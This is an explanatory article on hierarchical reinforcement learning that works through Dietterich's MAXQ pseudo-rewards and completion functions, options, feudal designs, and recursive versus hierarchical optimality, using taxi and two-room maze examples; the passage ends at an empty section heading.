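# Subgoal pseudo-rewards and option values in hierarchical reinforcement learning

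## Subgoals, values and the parts of a hierarchical agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into parts that work at different timescales. One part chooses a subgoal, such as reaching a doorway, and another finds the individual moves that lead there. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) trace attempts to treat a stretch of behaviour as a single unit back to the early 1970s.

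Many designers give the lower part its own reward for reaching the subgoal. The lower part can earn that reward even when reaching the subgoal doesn't help with the overall task, so it may learn a skill the task doesn't need. How much this happens depends on which reward each part of the agent receives and what each part stores.

### States, rewards and stored values

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and lands in a new state $S_{t+1}$. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The task reward is the reward that the overall task defines; many papers call it the environment reward or extrinsic reward. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future task rewards with later ones counting for less:

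$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes with the next action and as 9 if it comes with the action after that.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is: $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An agent with good Q values can act well by picking the action with the largest Q value in each state, without a model of how the environment behaves.

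Q-learning is a common way to learn these numbers. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The new information is the reward just received plus the highest entry in the table for the next state, so the updated estimate depends partly on another estimate.

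In a chain of three states, an agent starts in a hall and can walk forward to a landing, then into a room where it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. The hall also has a side door that ends the episode with a reward of 3. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with every entry starting at zero. The table shows the two "forward" entries as the agent repeatedly walks to the room, and then after someone removes the reward from the room.

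| Trip | Hall, forward | Landing, forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| after many | 9 | 10 |
| reward removed, 1 | 9 | 5 |
| reward removed, 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| reward removed, 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| reward removed, 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

The 9 in the hall is a cached value, a stored estimate of future reward that the agent uses without recomputing where the reward comes from. Caching lets the agent choose with little computation, since it only has to compare 9 with 3, but it also makes the agent slow to respond to change. On the first trip to the empty room, the hall entry stays at 9 because the landing entry is still 10 when the agent looks it up. The agent walks to the empty room four times before the hall entry drops below 3 and the agent takes the side door instead. The hall entry falls because a chain of updates connects it to the task reward.

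### Long tasks and longer units

On the first successful trip, only the entry next to the reward changed, and the hall entry changed on the second. If the room were a hundred moves away, the starting state's entry would not change until the hundredth successful trip, and an agent that begins by moving at random might wander for a very long time before it succeeded once. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, attributes the slowness of ordinary "flat" learning to the length of the paths along which information about reward has to travel backwards.

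Longer courses of action let the reward affect the estimated value of the start in fewer trips. When ten courses of action, each ten moves long, cover the same hundred moves, this happens on the tenth trip. They also help the agent find the reward. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that a subgoal can be easier to reach than the task's own goal, and that an agent explores further by committing to a coherent course of action than by choosing each move separately.

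Sutton and colleagues showed the effect on planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Their planner had a correct model of the grid and computed values by repeatedly sweeping over all the cells. When it used only single moves, two sweeps gave correct values only to cells within two moves of the goal, and most cells still had a value of zero. Sutton and colleagues then gave the planner eight options, ready-made courses of action that each led from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. With these, two sweeps produced a complete and optimal policy. They acknowledge that the test was favourable because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single moves.

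To plan or learn with such units, the agent needs a value equation for actions that take different amounts of time. Let $N$ be the number of time steps that an action lasts. Dietterich writes the value of a state as

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N \mid s,\pi(s))\left[R(s',N \mid s,\pi(s)) + \gamma^N V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the action ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps, and $R$ is the reward collected along the way, discounted to the moment the action began. If every action lasts one step, $N$ is 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary one. Because $N$ is the exponent of $\gamma$, the value of the next state is discounted more when the action takes longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a five-step walk to a place worth 10 has a value of $0.9^5 \times 10$, about 5.9. A two-step walk to a place worth 8 has a value of $0.9^2 \times 8$, about 6.5, and is the better choice.

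An agent that learns from this equation in the simplest way updates its estimate once, when the long action ends. It compares alternatives only when the action starts and when it ends, which accounts for much of the saved effort but also creates a risk. Klissarov and colleagues observe that running a skill for many steps spreads out the effort of choosing it, but performance can suffer when conditions change and call for different behaviour. They add that the best policy can always be expressed in single moves, so a fixed set of longer actions may exclude it.

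### Who sets the subgoal, and who earns what

The main designs differ in how they divide the work, and the differences decide whose values contain the task reward.

In Dietterich's design, the programmer writes a hierarchy of subtasks. For a simulated taxi, these are navigating to a place, getting the passenger and delivering the passenger. Higher subtasks choose which lower ones to run. Each subtask has its own policy, which learns from the task rewards that arrive while the subtask runs and from a pseudo-reward, an internal reward that depends on where the subtask ends. The programmer sets the pseudo-reward for each ending. Any later reward for delivering the passenger goes to the subtasks above.

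Sutton and colleagues define an option as a course of action with a starting condition, its own policy and a rule for when it ends. An upper policy chooses among the options. In the basic form, the programmer supplies fixed options, which receive no reward of their own. Only the upper policy learns, using the task reward that accumulates while each option runs. The option value is the expected task return from starting an option in a state and following the upper policy once the option ends, so it includes only task reward. Many later systems instead learn each option's policy from a separate reward for reaching a subgoal.

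In feudal designs, a manager sets a subgoal and rewards the worker below it for carrying it out. The manager in turn earns reward from the level above, and the top manager is responsible for the overall task. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) requires managers to reward obedience "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers", a rule called reward hiding. A worker therefore earns full reward for achieving its subgoal even if the subgoal doesn't help with the task.

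A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can pursue many goals. The goal may come from a person, an upper policy or a language model. The policy is rewarded for reaching the goal it is given, and the agent usually learns a value function that also takes the goal as input and estimates how well the agent can reach it from a given state. This value function does not measure whether the goal is worth reaching, so another part of the system has to determine that.

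### Means and ends

In the chain, the landing was worth 10 to the agent only because the room came next, and its value fell when the reward in the room went away. The agent valued the landing as a means to reaching the room. It valued reaching the room as an end, because the reward there did not derive from anything further.

We can split the agent into a manager, which chooses between the landing and the side door, and a worker, which earns a pseudo-reward of 10 for reaching the landing, where its job finishes. The worker's value for walking forward from the hall settles at 10. If someone empties the room, the manager's value for sending the worker to the landing falls as it did in the table, because the manager uses the landing as a means of getting to the room. The worker's value stays at 10 permanently, because its pseudo-reward depends only on reaching the landing.

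Observing the agent at one moment cannot always distinguish the two cases. Just after the room loses its reward, the single agent in the table also keeps walking forward and still has a high value for doing so. The cases can then be distinguished only through further experience, because updates lower the cached value of a means but never lower the worker's value.

### Three tests

An experimenter can examine any such agent for three distinct faults by changing one thing and holding the rest still.

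Persistence is continuing towards a subgoal after another choice has become better for the task. An experimenter can test for it by letting the agent set off towards a subgoal, then changing the state so that the subgoal is no longer useful, for example by opening a shortcut to the final goal. The task reward and the subgoal stay the same. Following Sutton and colleagues, the experimenter compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again in the present state. Persistence is measured by the steps the agent takes after choosing again has become more valuable, and by the return it loses by taking them. In a small environment the experimenter can compute the true values instead of relying on the agent's own, which may be out of date. A control run, in which a copy of the agent starts in the same changed state with no subgoal under way, helps to identify the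 cause. If the copy takes the shortcut, the original kept going because it was committed to its subgoal. If the copy also heads for the old subgoal, the problem is in the agent's values.

Misdirection is competent pursuit of a subgoal that does not serve the task. An experimenter can produce it by overriding the upper policy and giving the lower part a useless subgoal, while leaving the state and the task reward unchanged. The experimenter then measures how often the agent reaches the subgoal and how much task reward it collects. A high success rate with a poor return is misdirection. If the agent also fails to reach the subgoal, the fault is incompetence, and a run with a useful subgoal will show whether the lower part can reach subgoals at all. The override shows only how the lower part responds to a bad subgoal. To learn whether the agent chooses bad subgoals itself, the experimenter has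 to let the upper policy choose and score its choices against the task.

A subgoal's learned value is decoupled from the task reward if it contains none of that reward, and so does not change when the task reward does. The test is to change the task reward, keep the states, subgoals and pseudo-reward fixed, and read the lower part's value immediately and again after the agent has had plenty of new experience. The value is decoupled if it is still unchanged at the second reading. The first reading alone proves little because the value may not have been updated yet, as when the hall entry stayed at 9 after a trip to the empty room. Changing the reward on the way to the subgoal and the reward beyond it in separate runs is useful, because a subtask of Dietterich's kind counts the reward it collects before it ends but not the reward that comes after.

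An agent can have one fault without the others. The basic option's values are based on task reward and it is not decoupled, but it will still persist if the agent always runs it to the end. A decoupled worker may do no harm if its manager quickly detects when a subgoal is no longer useful and can interrupt the worker.

Suppose a restaurant owner pays a driver forty pounds for each crate of fish brought from the harbour. One evening a burst pipe closes the kitchen while the driver is on the road. The driver hears about it but still fetches a crate that nobody can cook, which is persistence. Misdirection occurs the next week, when the owner orders mackerel by mistake instead of the cod the menu needs, and the driver promptly delivers excellent mackerel. Decoupling occurs in spring, when the restaurant turns vegetarian. The driver would still earn forty pounds for a crate of fish, so a trip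 to the harbour is worth as much to the driver as before. Only the owner, whose takings depend on the diners, has a reason to stop ordering fish.

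## The reward a subtask gets for reaching its subgoal

Dietterich's MAXQ method keeps a subtask's pseudo-reward out of the values that the rest of the agent uses to compare subtasks. He explains the method with the simulated taxi.

### The taxi and its subtasks

The taxi drives on a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of the marked squares and wants to go to one of them. The agent has six actions: a move in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown. Each action gives a reward of −1, delivering the passenger gives 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger illegally gives −10. The problem has 500 states, because the taxi can be on 25 squares, the passenger can be in 5 places (the marked squares or the taxi) and there are 4 destinations. The episode ends with the delivery, and rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

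The programmer splits the job into subtasks and lists what each of them may use:

- Root is the whole job. It can call Get and Put.
- Get fetches the passenger. It can call Navigate and Pickup.
- Put delivers the passenger. It can call Navigate and Putdown.
- Navigate(t) drives to the marked square t. It can use only the four moves.

Dietterich draws this as a diagram called the task graph. A subtask that calls another is its parent, and the one it calls is its child. Formally, subtask $i$ consists of three things, $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde R_i \rangle$:

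- $T_i$ is the ending condition. It divides the states into those where the subtask can run and those where it stops.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions the subtask can choose from, which may be single actions or other subtasks.
- $\tilde R_i(s')$ is the pseudo-reward for ending in state $s'$. It is zero wherever the subtask is still running.

A subtask runs until it reaches one of its ending states, and then its parent chooses again. Dietterich adds in *MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that if a subtask higher up ends first, the agent immediately abandons every subtask running below it.

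### Splitting a value between child and parent

Let $V(i,s)$ be the task reward that the agent expects to collect from state $s$ until subtask $i$ ends. Suppose subtask $i$ begins by calling child $a$, which runs for $N$ steps and stops in state $s'$. The reward then falls into two parts, before and after the child stops:

$$V(i,s) = E\left[\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1} r_N\right) + \gamma^N\left(r_{N+1} + \gamma r_{N+2} + \cdots\right)\right]$$

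Here $r_k$ is the task reward for the $k$-th step, and the second bracket stops when subtask $i$ ends. The part before is the child's own value, $V(a,s)$. Dietterich calls the part after it the completion function and writes it $C(i,s,a)$. It is the reward that the agent expects to collect in finishing subtask $i$ once the child has stopped:

$$C(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^N\,Q(i,s',\pi_i(s'))$$

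Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of subtask $i$. The value of calling child $a$ is the sum of the two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The same equation applies at every level, because $V(a,s)$ is the $Q$ value of whatever the child does first. At the lowest level, the value of a single action is its expected immediate reward. The agent therefore stores only the completion values and these expected rewards, and adds them to get every other value.

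Suppose the taxi is one move south of the red square, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue. The best route takes one move, a Pickup, seven moves and a Putdown. Those ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ reaches the same number from the bottom up:

| Subtask | What it calls | Value of the call, $V$ | Completion, $C$ | Sum, $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate(red) | North | −1 | 0 | −1 |
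| Get | Navigate(red) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Root | Get | −2 | 12 | 10 |

Navigate has nothing left to do after the move north, so its completion value is 0. Get still needs a Pickup, so its completion value is −1. Root needs eight more actions after Get finishes, so its completion value is 20 − 8 = 12. The delivery reward appears only in Root's completion value, so Get's value is −2 regardless of the size of that reward.

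### How pseudo-reward contaminates the values above

In the table, each sum becomes the value of the call on the next row. If a programmer simply adds a pseudo-reward to a subtask's ordinary reward, the pseudo-reward is passed up the same way. Dietterich says this would "contaminate" the completion values throughout the hierarchy, because the agent would in effect be learning a different task with a different reward.

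One of his variations on the taxi problem shows what could go wrong. In it, the taxi has a fuel tank, each move uses one unit, and running out of fuel before the delivery gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode. Root can call an additional subtask, Refuel, in which the taxi drives to a filling station and fills its tank.

Suppose the taxi is in the same state as before, with enough fuel for the whole trip. Refuelling would take 5 actions, and from the filling station, fetching and delivering the passenger would take another 14. Calling Refuel first is therefore worth −5 + (20 − 14) = 1, and calling Get first is worth 10, so Root should call Get. Now suppose the programmer gives Refuel a pseudo-reward of 15 for a full tank. If Refuel's value includes the pseudo-reward, it rises from −5 to 10, and calling Refuel first appears to be worth 16. Root then calls Refuel first, even though the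 taxi doesn't need fuel.

### Two completion functions

Dietterich's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, prevents this by storing two completion values for each subtask, state and action. The inside value, $\tilde C$, includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose its own actions. The outside value, $C$, contains only task reward, and the parent uses it to compute the value of calling the subtask.

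The agent updates both each time a child of subtask $i$ finishes:

1. Child $a$ runs from state $s$ and stops in $s'$ after $N$ steps.
2. The agent finds the best next action in $s'$ according to the inside values. This is the action $a^*$ with the highest $\tilde C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')$.
3. It updates the inside value, adding the pseudo-reward:

$$\tilde C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N\left[\tilde R_i(s') + \tilde C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

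4. It updates the outside value, using the same $a^*$ and leaving out the pseudo-reward:

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N\left[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

The $V$ in both formulas is the outside one, so no pseudo-reward from lower subtasks gets in either.

Suppose the taxi fills its tank at the filling station. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and both completion values start at 0. Refuel ends because the tank is full, so the update adds no value for a next action.

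| | Inside value of Fillup | Outside value of Fillup |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 |
| After one visit | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| After many visits | 15 | 0 |

The Fillup action itself has a reward of −1. Filling the tank is eventually worth 14 inside Refuel but −1 outside it. Root therefore values the whole Refuel subtask at −5, its real reward, and correctly calls Get.

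Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. In such a policy, each subtask maximizes its own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. All the levels can learn at the same time, so Root can start before Navigate has finished learning.

### What programmers choose as pseudo-reward

The pseudo-reward of 15 in this example never changes how Refuel behaves, because every route ends with a full tank and so gets the same 15. A pseudo-reward affects a subtask's choices when the subtask can end in more than one way.

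Dietterich's experiments include a maze task from Leslie Kaelbling, in which an agent navigates by heading for landmarks. His subtask for reaching a landmark ends when the agent arrives or strays too far from the area around it. Each move gives a reward of −1, so without a pseudo-reward the agent would learn to leave the area whenever the boundary was closer than the landmark. Dietterich usually marks some endings as goals and gives them a pseudo-reward of 0. All other endings get the same penalty, such as −100, which is large enough that reaching a goal is always better. He reports that this worked very well on the problems he tried.

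The penalty doesn't have to match the real harm, and that can affect behaviour. Suppose that Navigate(station) in the fuel example ends when the taxi reaches the station or leaves the surrounding streets. The station is one square north of the taxi and the boundary is one square east. Moving north gets the taxi to the station nine times in ten, but otherwise the taxi slides over the boundary. A detour to the west takes three moves and carries no risk. Once the agent has learned these values, they are:

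| Choice | Inside value | Outside value |
|---|---|---|
| Go east, out of the area | −1 − 100 = −101 | −1 |
| Go north | −1 − 0.1 × 100 = −11 | −1 |
| Take the detour | −3 | −3 |

Navigate takes the detour because it has the highest inside value. The parent's value for calling Navigate here is −3, even though the outside column contains higher values, because the agent computes the outside value of the action that the subtask will actually take. This is why both updates use the same $a^*$. If the outside update picked its own best action, the parent's value for calling Navigate would be −1, but the actual return would always be −3.

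If sliding over the boundary adds about five moves to the taxi's trip, going north adds 1.5 on average. The detour wastes 1.5 moves because the −100 penalty for leaving the area is far larger than the true loss. The parent has the correct value for the detour, so it can decide whether refuelling is worthwhile or whether another station would be better. But it can't make Navigate go north, because Navigate chooses its route by the inside values.

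The outside values therefore keep the pseudo-reward from distorting the parent's estimate of the reward a subtask collects, but the subtask can still learn to end in the wrong terminal state. Dietterich shows that a badly chosen pseudo-reward can make the learned policy arbitrarily worse than the best policy the hierarchy allows.

### Which changes in the task reward reach a subtask

A subtask in MAXQ is decoupled from some of the task reward and not from the rest. Going back to the taxi one move south of the red square, we can change the task reward in two ways and let the agent relearn its values:

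| Task reward | Value of Get | Root's completion value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| Delivery earns 5 instead of 20 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Each move costs 2 instead of 1 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

Get's value changes when the penalty for each move increases, because the taxi moves while Get is running. It stays the same when the reward for delivery decreases, because the delivery happens after Get has ended. More experience will not change this, whereas it does change the value of the hall in the chain of three states.

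The inside values respond to the same changes, with the pseudo-reward added. If the programmer gave Get a pseudo-reward of 15 for picking up the passenger, its inside value would be 13, 13 and 12 in the three cases. The programmer sets the 15, and nothing in the task can change it.

So neither of the agent's two estimates of the same behaviour includes the task reward for later events. Only Root's completion value does. If picking up passengers became a waste of time, Get would still do it efficiently whenever Root called it, and Root would have to stop calling it. Root can do this in MAXQ because it has an accurate estimate of the task reward Get will collect. Dietterich credits this for part of MAXQ's advantage over the feudal method on Dayan and Hinton's own maze task. In the feudal agent, each level chooses using values learned only at that level, without estimates of the task reward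 the levels below will collect.

### What the separation buys

Dietterich accepts this decoupling because it lets the agent ignore most of the world's state within a subtask. Navigate's ending condition and pseudo-reward depend only on where the taxi is and where it is going. The best route to the red square is the same whether or not the taxi is carrying a passenger, so the agent can learn Navigate once and use it in both Get and Put. Dietterich calls such subtasks context-free.

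This saves a lot of memory. If the agent stores a separate value for every state, Navigate needs 8,000 completion values: 4 moves × 500 states × 4 possible targets. If it ignores the passenger, it needs only 400, which is 4 moves × 25 squares × 4 targets. Similar savings apply elsewhere:

| Part of the agent | Values stored using the full state | Values stored using only what matters |
|---|---|---|
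| The six single actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000 values for the taxi task. MAXQ needs over four times as much memory if its subtasks ignore no state information, and about a fifth as much if they ignore everything they safely can. Root needs only 16 values because Get always leaves the taxi at the passenger's starting place, wherever the taxi began, so Root's completion value depends only on the 4 starting places and 4 destinations. This saving requires an undiscounted task, because with discounting Root would also have to account for how long Get takes.

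MAXQ's memory savings disappear when its subtasks can't ignore any part of the state. In a large maze devised by Ron Parr, where every part of the state mattered, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning but stored 52,043 values, while Q-learning stored fewer than 16,704.

In Dietterich's account, the ending condition and pseudo-reward stop information about value from passing between a subtask and its surroundings. This separation also makes the subtask compact and reusable. If Navigate's values depended on what comes next, its state would have to include the passenger's destination, which would undo most of the reduction in its state space.

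A programmer may have to separate a subtask even from a penalty that its own actions can cause, as in the taxi task with a fuel tank. The −20 for running out of fuel arrives while Navigate is running, so by the rules above it belongs in Navigate's values. But those values can't predict when the penalty will come if Navigate's state leaves out the fuel level. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to split the task reward, so that Navigate still gets −1 for each move and only Root gets the −20. Navigate's state can then leave out fuel, and Root has to make sure that the taxi refuels in time.

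Ignoring the passenger also makes Navigate persist with an outdated destination. In another version of the taxi problem, Dietterich made the moves unreliable and gave the passenger a 30% chance of changing destination once the taxi had moved one square from the pickup point. By then Put has usually called Navigate with the old destination. Navigate can't detect the change, and Put can't choose again until Navigate ends, so the taxi drives to the old destination before it turns towards the new one.

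Dietterich averaged the results of 100 training runs. MAXQ with the reduced tables reached the best performance possible under its hierarchy after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took about twice as long to reach that level. Without the reduced tables, MAXQ was slower than ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning eventually found the best policy for the task, but MAXQ's performance stayed below that policy's because the hierarchy responded too slowly to the passenger.

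He then had the agent return control to Root after a set number of moves, which started at 500 and fell by 10 each episode until Root chose again after every move. Performance dipped for a while because the taxi was making decisions in places where it had little experience. It then recovered to match that of the best policy for the task, with the subtasks and pseudo-rewards unchanged.

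## Recursive and hierarchical optimality

MAXQ-Q learns a recursively optimal policy, which can be worse than the best policy its hierarchy allows. The best policy the hierarchy allows can in turn be worse than the best policy for the task.

### Three standards for a policy

- A flat optimal policy has the highest expected return of all policies for the task. It can choose any single action in any state.
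- A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest expected return of all policies that the hierarchy allows.
- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy earns as much as possible for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. What counts is the task reward that arrives while the subtask runs, plus its pseudo-reward.

A recursively optimal policy also obeys the hierarchy's limits on which actions a subtask can use and when it ends, so for any starting state the values come in a fixed order:

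$$V^{\text{recursive}}(s) \;\le\; V^{\text{hierarchical}}(s) \;\le\; V^{\text{flat}}(s)$$

The gap in value between hierarchically optimal and flat optimal policies, which appeared in the taxi task where the passenger changes destination, closes when the hierarchy allows some flat optimal policy. A programmer can ensure this by including every primitive action alongside the extended ones, as Sutton and colleagues did with their options. Dietterich notes that it then becomes hard to prove anything about how much the extended actions speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down.

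A recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal when each subtask can end in only one state and the task is undiscounted. The total return is then the reward collected inside the subtask plus the value of the ending state. That value doesn't depend on the subtask's policy, so the policy that collects the most reward inside the subtask is also best overall. Dietterich thinks nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier researchers had worked with subtasks that had a single ending state.

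With discounting, a single exit state doesn't guarantee that a recursively optimal policy is hierarchically optimal, because the time of arrival matters. Suppose the rest of the task is worth 10 from the exit and $\gamma = 0.9$. A direct route takes one move and earns nothing on the way, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A detour takes three moves and earns 1 on the first, so it is worth $1 + 0.9^3 \times 10 = 8.29$. A policy that maximizes only the reward within the subtask takes the detour, even though the direct route is worth more overall.

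Neither hierarchical nor recursive optimality implies the other. Dietterich shows this with a small maze.

### The two-room maze

Two doors connect two rooms. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The programmer defines two subtasks, Exit and GotoGoal. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0. GotoGoal then takes the robot to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from just beyond the upper door and 6 moves from just beyond the lower door, so the doors are worth −2 and −6 respectively.

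Let $d_u$ and $d_l$ be the number of moves from the robot's cell to just beyond the upper and the lower door. The whole trip takes $d_u + 2$ moves by the upper door and $d_l + 6$ by the lower. The lower door is better only if

$$d_l + 6 < d_u + 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d_u - d_l > 4$$

The lower door is the better choice only when it is more than 4 steps nearer. But Exit takes the lower door whenever it is nearer, because within Exit each move has a reward of −1 and both doors give the same reward. It therefore chooses the wrong door wherever the lower door is nearer by less than 4 steps. The table shows the cells beside the dividing wall, assuming the doors are four rows apart, which is consistent with the two door values.

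| Moves to upper door | Moves to lower door | Whole trip by upper | Whole trip by lower | Door Exit takes | Moves wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 | upper | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | upper | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | either | 0 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | lower | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | lower | 0 |

In the fourth row, the robot leaves by the lower door and takes 8 steps, when it could have taken 6. A policy that always uses the upper door is both hierarchically optimal and flat optimal here, but it isn't recursively optimal, because Exit could have finished sooner in the last two rows. The policy that takes the nearest door is recursively optimal, but neither hierarchically nor flat optimal.

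In the middle row both doors are equally good for Exit, so there are two recursively optimal policies, one of which takes 4 unnecessary moves. Dietterich's MAXQ-Q breaks ties in a fixed order so that it converges to a single policy, but that order is arbitrary with respect to the rest of the task.

Root's estimates are all correct. In the fourth row, its value for calling Exit is −2 and its completion value is −6, which add up to the true value of −8. Root can't use this information because Exit is the only subtask it can call in the left room. Returning control to Root after every move, which fixed the taxi's problem with the changed destination, would not help here. Root would call Exit again, and Exit would again mildly misdirect the agent by taking the shortest route to the lower door, which is the wrong one.

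### Repairing the maze with the right pseudo-rewards

Dietterich fixes this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. In the fourth row, the return for Exit is now $-4 - 2 = -6$ through the upper door and $-2 - 6 = -8$ through the lower, so its best policy goes to the upper door. These are the returns for the whole trip, so the best policy for Exit is now also the best policy for the task. For a subtask's best policy to match the flat optimum in general, the subtask must also have every primitive action available.

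But −2 and −6 are the negatives of the lengths of the shortest routes from each door to the goal, so a programmer who knows them has already solved the right room. That is easy in this maze because the robot never goes back through a door, so the right room can be solved first. If the rooms led back into one another, the value of each door would depend on the policies in all the other rooms, and finding the pseudo-rewards would require solving the whole task.

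The repaired subtask is also specific to one goal. Suppose the goal moves so that the lower door is worth −2 and the upper −6, but the pseudo-rewards stay the same. From the cell in the fourth row, Exit still goes to the upper door, and the trip takes $4 + 6 = 10$ moves instead of the $2 + 2 = 4$ it would take through the lower door. With both pseudo-rewards at 0, Exit would have taken the lower door. Like the zeros, the hand-set −2 and −6 do not change with the task reward, and from this cell they lead to a longer trip once they are out of date.

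Dietterich suggests a compromise for cases where the programmer has a few candidate pseudo-rewards in mind. The programmer writes one copy of the subtask for each candidate, and the agent learns which copy to call. One copy of Exit could penalise the lower door and another the upper door. At Root, the agent would then compare −4 − 2 = −6 with −2 − 6 = −8 and pick the first copy. After the goal moved, it would learn to pick the second.

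### Computing what the exits are worth

In 1995 Dean and Lin published a method that finds the exit values by repetition, for an agent that already has a model of the environment. It divides the states into regions, such as rooms, and, as Dietterich and Parr describe it, works like this:

1. Guess a value for each state through which the agent can leave a region.
2. Find the best policy inside each region, treating the guesses as fixed.
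3. Compute what the exit states are worth under those policies, and replace the guesses.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

If the initial guess is 0 for both doors, the first round in the maze sends the robot to the nearest door. It also solves the right room, which gives door values of −2 and −6. The second round corrects the left room. Two rounds are enough because the right room doesn't depend on the left. Dietterich reports that Dean and Lin proved their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. However, every round solves all the regions again, which is not always faster than solving the flat problem once.

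*Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013; first presented in 1998) avoids the repetition by building a cache of policies for each region. Whatever the values of the region's exits, at least one policy in the cache is close to optimal. The regions must be weakly coupled, meaning that only a few states connect them.

The method works because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the exit values. In the fourth row of the maze table, going to the upper door is worth $-4 + V_u$ and going to the lower door is worth $-2 + V_l$, where $V_u$ and $V_l$ are the values of the doors. The choice therefore depends only on the difference $V_u - V_l$. It changes at a different value of this difference in each of the five rows (−4, −2, 0, 2 and 4), so six policies cover every pair of door values.

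Parr's method finds such a set for any region:

1. Start with the policy that is best when every exit has its lowest possible value.
2. Search for the exit values at which the cache does worst. This takes a series of linear programs, which find the highest value of a linear function within linear limits.
3. If the error there is more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, add the best policy for those exit values and search again. Otherwise stop.

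The agent then solves a small high-level problem whose only states are the connecting states and whose actions are the cached policies. If the error in every region is at most $\varepsilon$, the combined policy is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the flat optimum.

Parr tested this on a room with 25 states and two exits. Moves went in an unintended direction 20% of the time, $\gamma$ was 0.95, and each exit could have any value from 0 to 20. Parr's search needed 22 policies for a tolerance of 0.01, and the same 22 were enough for 0.001. Storing a best policy for each point on a fine grid of exit values would take 4 million policies for the first tolerance and 400 million for the second. The room needs more than two policies because a robot with unreliable moves can leave through the wrong exit. As the gap between the exit values grows, the best route stays close to the walls to avoid the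 worse exit.

The 22 policies took a few seconds to compute, and the agent can reuse them in any task that contains the same room. If the reward moves to another room, the caches for the rooms without reward remain valid, and the agent only has to solve the upper problem again.

Building the cache takes a lot of computation. Step 2 can require a linear program for each combination of entry state, state, action and cached policy. With 25 states, 4 actions and 22 policies, that is up to 2,200 linear programs per entry state, although Parr can skip many by reusing earlier results. Dietterich calls the method "quite inefficient" for this reason. Parr had no proof that the cache stays small, and in some problems it could grow exponentially with the size of the region. Like Dean and Lin's method, Parr's needs a model of the environment.

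Later work reduced the computation needed to alternate between solving regions and solving the whole problem. Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012), in *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, split the states at bottlenecks, build a smaller problem from the bottlenecks alone, and repeat this to get several levels. Their algorithm alternates between coarse and fine solutions and converges to the global optimum from any starting point. For a problem with $n$ states, each round takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, provided that the problem splits neatly enough.

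### Adding the reward that comes after the subtask

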